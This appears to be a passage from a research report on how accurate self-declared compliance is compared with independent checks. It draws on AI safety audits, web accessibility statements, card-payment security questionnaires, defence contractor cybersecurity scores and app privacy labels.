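The commitment comes from an accord that the White House released in September. Desai (2026) points out in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and still say it had kept its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors'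 work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from such rules, but the gap in the accord exists regardless.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor's commentary, openly argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Adverse selection can also occur among auditors. If customers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, AI companies have little reason to pay for the thorough one, and those with the most to hide have good reason to avoid it.

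Brundage and colleagues would bar auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, but they recognise that an auditor may still fear losing next year's contract or access to the company. They suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, and that people wait before moving between auditors and those companies. They also want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies. Rules in other fields treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A specialist in frontier AI has so few possible clients that it would struggle to stay below that limit.

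They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. Someone would have to oversee this body too, but that is less of a problem if the body takes no fees from AI companies and repeats enough audits to catch careless work. The precedent is only partly encouraging, since financial auditors still struggle with conflicts of interest.

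Supporters of checking can fairly reply that flawed auditors don't make unchecked declarations more reliable. An auditor may want to keep a client, but the company usually has far more at stake in launching its product. Sceptics can answer that a bad check may be worse than none if it makes people less careful, as a trust seal on an untrustworthy website can.

### Four disputed questions

Defenders of self-declaration, supporters of independent checks and critics of weak standards disagree on four questions, and evidence can help to answer most of them.

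1. How often are declarations false, and why? If false declarations are rare or concern trivial faults, compulsory checks may not be worth their cost. If they are common, the remedy depends on whether error or deceit is the main cause.
2. Do outside checkers do better than declarants? Supporters of audits expect independence and expertise to produce more accurate results. Critics expect checkers to miss faults when the client chooses them, pays them and limits what they see.
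3. Can penalties replace routine checks? Defenders of self-declaration think so, if the threat is credible. MITRE's account of defence contracting suggests otherwise, unless weak enforcement explains the failures there.
4. Can anyone check AI safety claims at all? An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test it promised to run. It is much harder to establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the testers may simply have failed to bring it out, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the deepest audits they describe are not yet technically feasible.

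## Web accessibility declarations compared with test results

Web accessibility provides some of the best evidence on how often declarations are false, because the pages are public and the criteria are precise. In the most useful exercise, experts re-tested pages that New Zealand government agencies had already assessed themselves.

### New Zealand's self-assessments

In September 2017, New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs asked 33 government agencies to assess their own websites. Access Advisors' *2017 Web Standards Self-Assessments Report* (2018) analyses the results from 30 of them. Each agency ran ten manual tests on 20 pages. One test was whether every image had a text equivalent, which software can read aloud to a blind visitor. Another was whether a visitor could do everything with a keyboard instead of a mouse. The department meant the tests to be "easy to use by almost anyone",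 and staff could attend workshops on them.

Access Advisors, a consultancy that belongs to New Zealand's Blind Foundation, then re-tested a home page, a contact page and one other page from each agency. For most tests, a page received separate marks for desktop, tablet and phone. The agencies' marks were right about 75% of the time.

| Test | Agencies' pass rate (20 pages each) | Audit pass rate (3 pages each) | Marks re-tested | Changed to fail | Changed to pass |
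|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61% | 8% | 270 | 139 | 1 |
| Keyboard | 45% | 19% | 270 | 93 | 13 |
| Headings | 65% | 40% | 270 | 89 | 13 |
| Lists | 86% | 82% | 270 | 30 | 51 |
| Tables | 95% | 94% | 270 | 12 | 11 |
| Captions and transcripts | 93% | 94% | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Links to other file types | 91% | 94% | 270 | 9 | 35 |
| Contact information | 65% | 77% | 90 | 6 | 11 |
| Home page | 82% | 96% | 90 | 1 | 2 |
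| Printable pages | 76% | 91% | 90 | 4 | 18 |
| All ten tests | 76% | 65% | 2,160 | 383 | 155 |

The two pass rates cover different numbers of pages, but that doesn't explain the gap. The last two columns compare marks for the same pages, and they imply that the agencies had passed 59% of the image marks that the auditors re-tested. Similar pass rates can also hide mistakes. The auditors changed 23 of the marks for tables, but the errors in each direction almost cancelled out.

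Each pass mark works like a small declaration. Because every agency had to mark every test, the exercise gives direct figures for a and b, the shares of conforming and non-conforming items that declarants pass. The agencies passed 1,249 of the 1,404 items that the auditors passed, so a was 89%. They also passed 383 of the 756 items that the auditors failed, so b was 51%. Overall, the auditors agreed with about 77% of the agencies' pass marks.

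For images, the same person would have been right only 13% of the time (21 of 160 pass marks). The difference comes mainly from p, the share that conform, which was only 8% for images. The agencies were not much worse at spotting image faults, with b at 56%.

These figures are less precise than you would expect from 2,160 marks, because one fault could count three times, once for each screen size. Agencies also left many cells blank, mostly for tablets and phones, and Access Advisors had to count most of the blanks as passes. This probably made little difference, since the results for the three screen sizes were similar.

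### Lack of skill, time or honesty

Access Advisors attributes the errors to a lack of understanding. It points out that agencies were least accurate on images, keyboard use and headings, the three requirements their websites failed most often. Staff who don't understand a requirement are unlikely to build a page that meets it or to notice when a page doesn't.

That explanation is plausible, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because an assessor who overlooks half of all faults on every test will make the most mistakes on the tests with the most faults. The agencies passed 56% of the image marks that should have failed and 63% of the list marks that should have failed, even though Access Advisors considers the list test much simpler.

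The errors that made agencies look worse are better evidence against dishonesty, because an agency trying to look good would not fail pages that deserved to pass. On the seven tests other than images, keyboard use and headings, the auditors changed 128 marks from fail to pass and only 62 from pass to fail. The agencies also reported that their pages failed the keyboard test more than half the time.

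The agencies also had little to gain from exaggerating, because the published report left out their individual scores. The public couldn't compare them, although the department that ran the exercise could.

Assessors may have missed faults as much from lack of time as from lack of skill. Agencies had almost five months, and the department still extended the deadline three times. Two agencies never took part, one because of its budget. A trained assessor in a hurry can miss the same faults as an untrained one, so readers can't tell from the marks alone whether the assessor lacked time or skill.

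New Zealand's results are therefore best read as showing how much error can occur when there is little reason to lie. Where a declaration wins a contract or avoids a fine, any dishonesty would add to this error.

### Suppliers' reports and early website claims

Suppliers have a commercial reason to look good. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, DeLancey (2015) examined accessibility reports (VPATs) from 17 suppliers of databases, journals and other online resources. Western Kentucky University's library had requested the reports. DeLancey scanned three pages of each product with an automated tool, then checked every reported fault by hand.

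The scan could test 189 of the 272 answers in the 17 reports. For 37 of these (19.6%), the supplier had reported full compliance or marked the requirement "not applicable", but the scan contradicted the answer. Sixteen of the 17 reports contained at least one such error.

The 19.6% figure is lower than the error rate for claims of full compliance, because the 189 answers include some in which the supplier admitted a problem. Nine suppliers claimed full compliance for text descriptions of images, and the scan found descriptions missing from six of their products. Twelve claimed full compliance for online forms, and at least 11 of those products had faults. The scan may also have missed faults on pages it didn't visit.

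Some of these faults were minor, such as duplicate identifiers in a form's code, but others left search boxes and login fields without labels. Several answers suggest confusion. One supplier claimed that users could skip repeated navigation links because its pages could be bookmarked. Another apologised when the library questioned an answer, and promised to correct both the report and the product. These cases are consistent with honest mistakes, although a supplier that profits from a good report has little incentive to find out that the report is wrong.

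In March 2004, the web-testing company SciVisum examined more than 100 UK sites that claimed to be accessible and found that 40% fell short of the guidelines they claimed to meet, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Those guidelines were an earlier version of WCAG that was harder to test against, so some of the sites and SciVisum may have interpreted the requirements differently.

Professor Helen Petrie's team later looked at 500 financial and shopping sites, of which only 40 had an accessibility statement or logo. The team inspected a small sample of 20 of those 40 and found that only six described their accessibility accurately. Even so, b was low, because 92% of the 500 sites made no declaration.

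### Official monitoring in the UK and Europe

Public bodies in the EU must publish an accessibility statement that describes their website or app as fully, partially or not compliant. According to web-directive.eu, the statement should be accurate and based on an evaluation or an equally reliable measure, but a self-assessment is enough. The UK has similar rules. Governments test a sample of websites and apps, but they seldom report how many statements were false.

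The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 UK websites and 21 apps tested between January 2022 and September 2024. Auditors tested 52 of the websites in detail and found none fully compliant, with an average of 53 faults each. A quicker, largely automated test of the other 1,151 websites found no faults on ten of them.

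At first, the UK statements met the legal requirements for only 8% of websites that had the quicker test, 4% of those tested in detail, and none of the apps. A statement could fail for leaving out compulsory wording, so these figures don't measure how many statements were false. But the auditors often found faults that the statement didn't mention, and some organisations had copied the sample template without replacing the sample text.

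Austria publishes figures on both what operators declare and what testers find, and the Austrian Research Promotion Agency (FFG) collects the results. According to FFG's *Evaluation accessibility statements*, 57% of the websites and apps reviewed in 2024 had a statement, and 12% of those statements declared full compliance. Operators therefore claimed full compliance for about 7% of all the websites and apps reviewed.

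FFG's *In-depth checks websites* covers 23 websites a year, tested against 92 criteria. The best website failed 13 criteria in 2023 and 15 in 2024. FFG's *In-depth checks apps* covers 15 apps a year, tested against 120 criteria. The best app failed 10 criteria in 2023 and 14 in 2024. None of these websites or apps met all the WCAG criteria that applied to it.

FFG doesn't match each declaration to a test result, so these figures can't prove that any particular declaration was false. But if the 7% who claimed full compliance in 2024 were all correct, a random sample of 38 websites and apps would have only about a 6% chance of including no compliant ones. FFG's sample wasn't fully random, but even the best products in it were far from full compliance. Most of the declarations of full compliance were probably false.

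Even if every claim of full compliance were false, b would be only about 7%, because most operators of non-compliant products didn't claim full compliance. Of the Austrian statements in 2024, 65% declared partial compliance and 23% gave no status. An operator gains little by claiming full compliance when it can admit to partial compliance with no obvious penalty.

An operator can call its product "partially compliant" with little risk of being wrong, because the term covers any product that meets at least half the criteria but not all of them. Even so, 9% of the websites and 13% of the apps tested in 2024 met fewer than half of the WCAG criteria, and no operator described its product as non-compliant. FFG counted every product as partially compliant on the longer list of criteria, partly because it treated criteria that didn't apply as met.

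The National Disability Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025* (2025) covers in-depth reviews of 22 public bodies' websites. Six had no accessibility statement, and only one had a statement that met every requirement. These results concern whether statements existed and what they contained, so they don't show how many claims of compliance were false.

*Accessibility Declarations vs. Automated Audit Results* (2026) compares accessibility statements with automated test scores for 24 government websites in Poland, Germany, Sweden, Finland, Romania and Italy. None of the four Romanian sites had a statement that met EU rules. On an index of accessibility problems, Romania had the worst average score, 131, against 9.25 for Finland. Four sites per country are too few to show how accurate each country's declarations are. The bodies that supervise accessibility in Sweden, Finland and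 Italy declare only partial compliance for their own websites, so even specialists find the full standard hard to meet.

A perfect audit score is possible, however. In Luxembourg, the Information and Press Service's *2025* (2026) reports that 16 fully audited public websites scored 66% on average, but one of them, the government's Digital Accessibility Observatory, scored 100%.

### Declarations that go out of date

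Some inaccurate statements were probably true when site owners wrote them. Léonie Watson, who chaired an association of accessibility professionals, told Out-Law that owners concentrate on meeting targets at launch and do little to maintain accessibility as a site changes. In Luxembourg, only half of the public websites listed by the Information and Press Service had a statement updated in the previous three years, and for apps the share was 10%.

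The UK's repeat tests give some idea of how quickly websites become less accessible. The Government Digital Service compared two rounds of tests for 47 websites. After the first round, it recommended no further action against 23 of them because their owners had fixed the faults or planned to do so soon. After the second, it referred six of the 23 for possible enforcement. The service has seen organisations lose knowledge of accessibility when staff leave or change roles.

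A website can also become less accessible without any action by its owner. In 2025, the National Disability Authority noticed a sharp fall in some Irish websites' scores and traced it to a cookie consent tool from an outside company. The company eventually fixed the fault, but until then any public body using the tool could have had an outdated statement without knowing it.

### Why one fault makes a declaration false

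A website conforms to a WCAG level only if it meets every criterion that applies at that level. If it has a 98% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all 50 is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If the chance for each criterion is 95%, the overall chance falls to about 8%. A careful organisation can therefore make a false declaration because one caption has too little contrast. That declaration would add as much to a count of false declarations as one from a shop whose checkout blind customers can't use.

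New Zealand's marks have a milder version of this problem. A page could fail because of a single image without a text equivalent, so the 8% pass rate doesn't mean that 92% of images lacked a text equivalent.

However, many of the faults that official monitors find are serious. Ireland's central government website, gov.ie, met 87% of the criteria that applied to it, but reviewers found 16 faults and rated 12 of them serious or critical, meaning that they created major barriers for some disabled users or prevented them from using part of the content. Ireland's health service tested its new app for accessibility throughout development, and the app met 88% of applicable criteria on Android and 85% on Apple phones. This was a good result compared with the other products reviewed, but a declaration of full compliance would have been false.

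To judge whether disabled people can use a service, a reader needs to know which faults remain and whom they affect. A statement of partial compliance that accurately lists the service's faults can be more useful than a claim of full compliance that is almost true.

### The limits of tools and samples

Automated tools can prove some declarations false, but they miss many faults. Access Advisors gave ten New Zealand pages a full expert audit and compared the results with those of aXe, a widely used scanner. aXe found about 12% of the errors in how the pages marked up their structure, such as failing to link a label to its form field, and about 30% of the errors in how they identified buttons and other controls to assistive software. Its makers deliberately limit it to tests that don't raise false alarms, so a page with a clean result may still have faults that aXe doesn't look for.

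FFG's *Methodological details of monitoring* explains that Austria's automated checks, which cover 13 WCAG criteria, can find non-compliance but can't establish compliance. Scans therefore usually give a minimum rate of false declarations, provided someone checks that the reported faults are real, as DeLancey did.

Expert testers can rarely examine every page. In Austria's in-depth checks, testers choose pages to represent each type of content and service, then add a random selection. That makes them less likely to miss a common fault, but W3C's warning against declaring a whole website conformant based on a sample still applies. The ten UK websites with clean results may be fully accessible, but their owners couldn't truthfully claim that the government's test had shown it.

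## Security self-assessments by merchants and defence contractors

Much of what shops and defence contractors declare about their security involves private systems and office procedures, so the evidence on whether their declarations are true is more limited and less direct than it is for web pages. They also have more at stake than New Zealand's agencies did, because a shop needs its bank's approval to take card payments and a contractor needs a score on file to win work.

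### How merchants declare card security

A merchant's duties under the card industry's standard, PCI DSS, depend mainly on how many card payments it takes. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) describes a rough pattern that most card brands follow. Merchants with more than 6 million transactions a year need an on-site audit by an assessor approved by the PCI council. For those with between 1 million and 6 million, the audit may be compulsory or optional. Smaller merchants need only complete the self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ) and pass a regular remote scan, in which an outside company probes their internet-facing servers for known faults. Most merchants are small and therefore assess themselves.

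The scan covers little of what the merchant signs. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions on the most comprehensive version of the form, which is for merchants that process or store card data themselves. They classed 271 as questions about company policies or the capabilities of the merchant's software, none of which an outside scanner can verify automatically. A scanner can verify 31 of the other 69, or about 9% of the whole form. For the rest, the system relies on the merchant's honesty and competence.

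The acquirer, the bank that collects the form, is best placed to question it, but it earns money from the merchant. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) points out that a bank may hesitate to impose severe penalties for fear of losing the client. The card brand may also fine the bank if its merchants don't comply. The bank therefore risks an angry customer and a fine if it looks closely at a form, and it can avoid both by filing the form unread, unless something goes wrong.

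A member of the PCI council told Rahaman and colleagues that banks and card brands needed efficient, automated ways to inspect compliance reports. The researchers concluded that staff probably weren't screening millions of reports and questionnaires well by hand.

### A scan of 1,203 shops

To test real merchants, Rahaman and colleagues built a tool that could scan live websites without disrupting them. In 2019 they used it on 1,203 sites that take card payments. They picked 810 from ten categories, such as shopping and health, and 393 from the top and bottom of a list of the million most popular sites.

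The tool ran 17 tests. It found at least one "must-fix" fault, meaning one that should have barred the site from certification, on 1,031 sites (86%), and two or more on 520 (43%). Few of these were false alarms. The researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen sites by hand and found only one mistake.

The faults varied in seriousness. The most common must-fix fault, on 760 sites (63%), was a missing integrity check on scripts that a page loads from elsewhere. Without this check, a customer's browser will run a script that an attacker has altered to steal card details. The researchers rated the fault as medium severity because an attacker has to do some work to exploit it. Even if this fault hadn't counted, at least 271 sites (23%) would still have failed.

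High-severity faults were less common. They included sending sensitive information over an unencrypted connection (169 sites) and running a vulnerable version of remote-access software (112 sites). The tool reported 334 high-severity faults in total, so at most 28% of the sites had any.

These results show how many shops fell short, but the researchers never saw what the shops had declared. They assumed that most shops had passed an outside scan, because merchants have to show compliance to work with a bank. They acknowledged that banks might instead have let merchants operate without adequate reports.

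Only 172 of the 1,203 sites had no must-fix fault, which gives a rough idea of how many declarations were false. If half the sites had declared full compliance, at most 172 of those 602 declarations could have been true, so at least 71% would have been false. If all the sites had declared full compliance, at least about 86% of the declarations would have been false.

Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which faults should bar certification, and on the faults having existed when the merchants signed. Some declarations were probably true when signed and became false later, since safe server software may have a known flaw within a year. Some of the biggest sites would also have had an on-site audit, so their false declarations would be evidence against auditors as well as self-assessment.

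The results also do not show that merchants lied. Five of the six commercial scanners the researchers tested missed the problem with scripts, so a shopkeeper with a clean scan report could have signed in good faith. A direct test of the questionnaire would compare merchants' answers with an auditor's findings on the same systems, as Access Advisors did with New Zealand's web pages.

### What banks report to the card brands

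Even when a form is accurate, the card brand may receive an inaccurate report. Digital Transactions' *More Than 30% of Big Merchants Are Not PCI-Compliant*, an undated article that seems to come from the mid-2010s, describes a survey by the Merchant Acquirers' Committee, a trade association. The 25 acquirers that responded served 1.14 million merchants, about 15% of the American total. Visa's own published compliance rates relied on acquirers' reports about their merchants.

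| Merchant level | Visa transactions a year | Compliance rate published by Visa | Compliance rate in the acquirers' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | 97% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | 88% | 69% |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | Other merchants with less than 1 million | "Moderate" | 39% |

If the survey's rate held for all of Visa's roughly 450 Level 1 merchants, Visa had wrongly counted about 135 of them as compliant. At least 31% of the reports of compliance at this level would then be false.

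Branden Williams, the consultant who oversaw the survey, thought acquirers were over-reporting compliance, partly to avoid fines from the card networks. But he also gave more innocent explanations. A merchant might miss one of the standard's more than 200 requirements and still be at little risk of a breach, so the acquirer might report it as compliant. Some of the gap could also arise because merchants have their annual audits at different times of year.

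The survey isn't strong enough to show how much each explanation contributed. Williams discarded 75 of the 100 responses because they were incomplete, and the remaining 25 acquirers may not have been typical. At Level 3, the survey's compliance rate was higher than Visa's, which general over-reporting can't explain.

The survey suggests that acquirers faced little risk from over-reporting. Only 119 of the 1.14 million merchants, or about one in 9,600, had suffered a breach in the previous 12 months. Two respondents reported a fine after a breach, and the average fine was $18,500 per incident.

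### Compliance rates and penalty counts

More recent figures also suggest that few organisations meet the whole standard. Verizon, whose consulting arm publishes a report on payment security, found that 43.4% of organisations were fully compliant in 2020, 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023. Park and Hastings, who quote these rates, regard the 2023 figure as a temporary dip while organisations prepared for a new version of the standard, so they use the 2022 rate.

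These rates estimate p, the share of organisations that conform, and an organisation that misses a single requirement counts as a failure. They don't measure how many of the failing organisations declared compliance anyway. Some may have admitted that they fell short, because a merchant can keep taking cards while its bank knows it doesn't comply, usually for a modest penalty.

To examine whether weak enforcement explains the low rate, Park and Hastings compared PCI DSS with three sets of legal rules: HIPAA, which protects health data in the United States; the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law; and NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity. They gave PCI DSS a success rate of 32%, compared with 92% for HIPAA, 87% for the GDPR and 70% for NIS2, and found that success rates tended to be higher where enforcement was tougher.

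The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the four rates measure different things. For HIPAA and the GDPR, Park and Hastings had no direct figures for compliance, so they worked backwards from the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties / organisations)

In 2022, for example, they counted about 22 HIPAA penalties among 2.5 million to 3 million organisations, which gives a success rate of 91% to 93%. Under this formula, a regulator that never penalised anyone would have a success rate of 100%. If regulators had imposed ten times as many HIPAA penalties that year, the rate would have fallen to between 12% and 27%, even if no organisation had changed its behaviour.

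The multiplier of 10,000 is also arbitrary. With 1,000 instead, HIPAA and the GDPR would both have success rates of about 99%. With 100,000, the GDPR's success rate would be negative.

The same paper has more direct evidence on GDPR compliance, and it is much less favourable. Park and Hastings cite research in which only 30% of organisations in 2018, and 42% in 2019, could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal deadline of a month. The 70% for NIS2 is the projected share of EU member states that would write the directive into national law by the end of 2025, not a measure of what any company did.

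Stronger enforcement may still improve compliance, but these numbers aren't evidence that it does. Park and Hastings' criticism of the acquiring bank's conflict of interest doesn't depend on the formula. They propose that an independent authority monitor merchants and disclose which ones comply, so that customers could consider this when choosing where to shop.

### How defence contractors score themselves

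The Pentagon asks its contractors to report a score rather than just whether they comply. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must meet the 110 requirements that MITRE discussed, which come from a standard called NIST SP 800-171. Since late 2020, they have also had to score themselves against it. A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. Each missed requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average, so a contractor that met none would score −203.

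A contractor that scores below 110 has to write a plan for closing the gaps, but it can admit to them without automatically losing the work. That should make it easier to be honest than on the card industry's form, where a single "Not in Place" rules out a declaration of full compliance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), however, a contractor submits only a summary score for its self-assessment. An official who sees a score of 90 can't tell from the number which requirements the contractor claims to meet.

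The Pentagon assigns each score one of three assurance levels. A contractor's self-assessment, based on a review of its own written security plan, is called "basic". The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in it as "Low" because the contractor generated the score itself. Government staff carry out the "medium" and "high" assessments. According to SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, only the high assessment includes on-site or virtual verification. Contractors must give government assessors full access to their premises, systems and staff, and can dispute a medium or high score before the Pentagon posts it.

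The Pentagon is therefore open about how little a self-assessed score proves, yet it has awarded contracts on the strength of such scores.

### What government assessors have checked

Government assessors have checked only a small share of defence contractors. The Department of Defense (2024) reported in the rule establishing its certification programme that its assessment centre had checked 357 entities, including the largest contractors. It estimated that 8,350 medium and large entities would need an outside assessment under the programme. Even if all 357 were among them, the centre would have checked only about 4% of that group.

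The centre also gave priority to critical programmes, known threats and requests from senior officials rather than picking contractors at random, so its results would be a poor guide to the average contractor. The number of assessments doesn't show how accurate the contractors' own scores were.

Other evidence suggests a problem but does not measure its size. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SaltyCloud states that self-reported scores are usually higher than audited ones, and gives the example of MORSECORP, which agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. But SaltyCloud has a commercial interest in contractors' worries about audits, and a case that ended in a settlement is unlikely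 to be typical.

### The certification programme and its suspension

In 2019, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in order to move away from "self-attestation". In its current form, the programme has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. Contractors assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 requirements. Some contractors may assess themselves, but those with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years.
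- Level 3 covers the most critical unclassified information. It adds 24 requirements, and government staff carry out the assessment.

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. At Levels 2 and 3, their status lapses without this affirmation. This gives them a regular chance to correct a declaration that has become false, but nobody routinely checks the affirmation itself.

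The Pentagon introduced self-assessments under the programme in November 2025 and planned to begin requiring private assessments a year later. It expected assessors to complete only 135 private assessments in the first year, rising to 4,452 in the fourth. In March 2026, GAO warned that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few private assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying that contractors complied.

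On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside certification and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). It kept the self-assessments. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucratic burdens, especially for small businesses (Air University, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, SecurityWeek reported.

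Cost is a weaker argument against the audit than against the security requirements themselves. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 for a small firm. The Pentagon's estimates for an assessment, which GAO quotes, ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. Much of the larger sum is therefore presumably the cost of meeting the requirements. Contractors still have to meet them during the suspension, so abolishing the audit would save that money only for contractors that did not intend to comply.

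For a small firm, though, a bill of more than $100,000 every three years could be a real obstacle on its own.

The review attracted more than 1,100 responses, and over half of the respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, so they are better evidence of how much firms disliked it than of whether the audits would have worked. Davies also wanted a programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time, and that concern is fair for any certificate that lasts three years.

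The Cyber AB's *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI* called self-assessment a "failed methodology". The Cyber AB accredits the private assessors, so it stands to lose if the Pentagon stops using them.

The Pentagon had not restored the requirement by autumn. On 3 September it ordered contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their contracts, according to Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's analysis of the responses, still described the outside assessments as paused.

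In the meantime, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and some government-led evaluations. It has also put off a good test of self-assessment. Officials could have compared the scores that thousands of contractors gave themselves with the results of assessments by private firms.

### Rising scores and falling confidence

Defence contractors have become less sure of their own scores. In a vendor-commissioned survey of 302 contractors, the average score was 51, up from 33 in 2025 (MeriTalk, 2026). Of those that had submitted a score, 65% were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

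An average of 51 shows that contractors don't all claim full compliance, even though the government rarely checks. If the missed requirements carried average weight, a contractor with that score would be admitting that it fell short on about 21 of the 110 requirements. The rules may encourage such admissions, because they let a contractor report a gap along with a plan to fix it.

Approaching outside assessments could explain both the rise in scores and the fall in confidence. Contractors may have improved their security and also read the requirements more carefully, and so realised that some of their answers were uncertain. Or some may have raised their scores to look better to buyers, without evidence to support them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the change may partly reflect which firms answered each year. Vendors of compliance services also benefit when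 contractors doubt their scores.

If the doubts are justified, many contractors were too confident in 2024. The Pentagon still used the same version of the 110 requirements in 2026, so a contractor that had assessed itself carefully the first time had little reason to lose confidence.

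## Privacy labels and policies compared with what apps do

Researchers have tested developers' privacy declarations for thousands of apps, without asking the developers, by installing the apps on phones and recording what they send. Anyone can do this, whereas government assessors need a contractor's cooperation to examine its network.

### What researchers can compare

Researchers can compare an app's privacy label or privacy policy with the data that leaves the phone, or compare the label with the policy. A mismatch between the label and the policy suggests that one is wrong, but showing which one requires evidence of the app's behaviour.

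For Apple's label, developers choose from 32 kinds of data and six purposes, such as analytics or third-party advertising. Apple treats data as collected if it leaves the phone and the developer or a partner can keep it longer than needed to answer the immediate request. Developers must also declare what other companies' code collects inside their apps. Google's label separates the data a developer collects from the data the developer shares.

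Neither store vouches for these self-reported labels, and Apple states that it has not verified them. *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026) reports that nobody systematically checks Google's labels against the policies or the apps' behaviour. Apple doesn't seem to screen out contradictions either. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) found 91 apps whose labels said they collected phone numbers without linking them to the user.

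### How Lalaine tested Apple's labels

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lalaine*, carried out the most detailed test of Apple's labels. They worked in six steps:

1. They downloaded 366,685 iPhone apps between October 2021 and April 2022, along with their labels and policies.
2. They searched each app's code for Apple functions that return sensitive data, such as the phone's location, and found them in 161,262 apps.
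3. They used software to extract the kinds of data and purposes from each policy and compared them with the label. (The paper gives the number of mismatched apps as 164,056, but its subgroups add up to only 7,348.)
4. They picked 6,332 apps that used the sensitive functions or had mismatched texts. Each ran for three minutes on an iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, while software pressed buttons and filled in forms.
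5. They recorded the values that the phone gave to the app, such as its advertising identifier, and looked for the same values in the decrypted traffic. Keyword searches picked up other data, such as email addresses that a user types in.
6. They inferred why the app sent each item, using a model trained on 2,958 hand-labelled examples. Its clues included who received the data and which company's code had asked for it. The researchers checked 1,000 of its predictions by hand and found 94.3% correct.

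The test worked on 5,102 apps, and 3,423 of them (67%) had at least one error in their privacy labels. Some had more than one type of error.

| Error in the label | Apps | Share of apps tested | Data items affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the data altogether | 3,281 | 64% | 11,726 |
| Lists the data but gives the wrong purposes | 1,628 | 32% | 2,935 |
| Lists the data but only some of its purposes | 677 | 13% | 1,347 |

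The researchers chose apps that were more likely to have something to declare, so the 67% isn't an estimate for the whole App Store. On the other hand, the software missed many errors. When four students tested 81 randomly chosen apps by hand, they found errors in 64 (79%). About 89% of the errors that the software reported in these apps were real, but it found only about 61% of the errors that the students found.

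Of the 3,281 apps whose labels left out data that the app sent, 2,346 had a privacy policy that agreed with the label and also left out data. A matching policy is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that some developers declared the wrong purpose deliberately. For example, 347 developers declared that data was for "App Functionality", which users tend to find more acceptable, when the app used it for advertising. But the researchers also suggest that developers may carelessly treat most data collection as part of how the app works. Network traffic doesn't show whether a wrong declaration was deliberate or careless.

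### Planted data in the German App Store

Koch and colleagues tested 1,687 popular apps from the German App Store. They put recognisable information on an iPhone, such as a made-up device name, then opened each app and left it untouched for one minute. At least 276 apps sent some of this information even though their labels didn't mention it. That is 16% of the apps tested, but about 27% of the roughly 1,000 that had a label.

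Many of these omissions were minor. Of the 168 apps whose labels said they collected no data, 92 sent the version of the phone's operating system, but only eight sent the phone's location. Apple's definition of collection also gives developers a defence, because an outsider can see that data left the phone but not whether the company kept it. The true number of inaccurate labels is probably still higher than 276, because the researchers never used the apps and couldn't recognise planted data that an app had disguised.

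The advertising identifier, which lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps, is stronger evidence. Koch and colleagues found 282 apps that tried to send it, including 70 whose labels didn't declare identifiers for tracking. The phone supplied only zeros because the user hadn't given permission. A developer that only wanted to recognise a phone within its own apps could have used a different identifier, so these attempts suggest that somebody intended to track users. That wasn't necessarily the developer, because most of the requests went to Facebook, whose code developers often build into their apps.

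### Labels compared with other declarations

Researchers can study far more apps if they only compare texts. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (Ali, Balash and colleagues, 2024) used language models to compare the labels and policies of 474,669 iPhone apps. Among apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise. Only 4% of paid apps were labelled as collecting data linked to users, but the policies suggested that 76% did.

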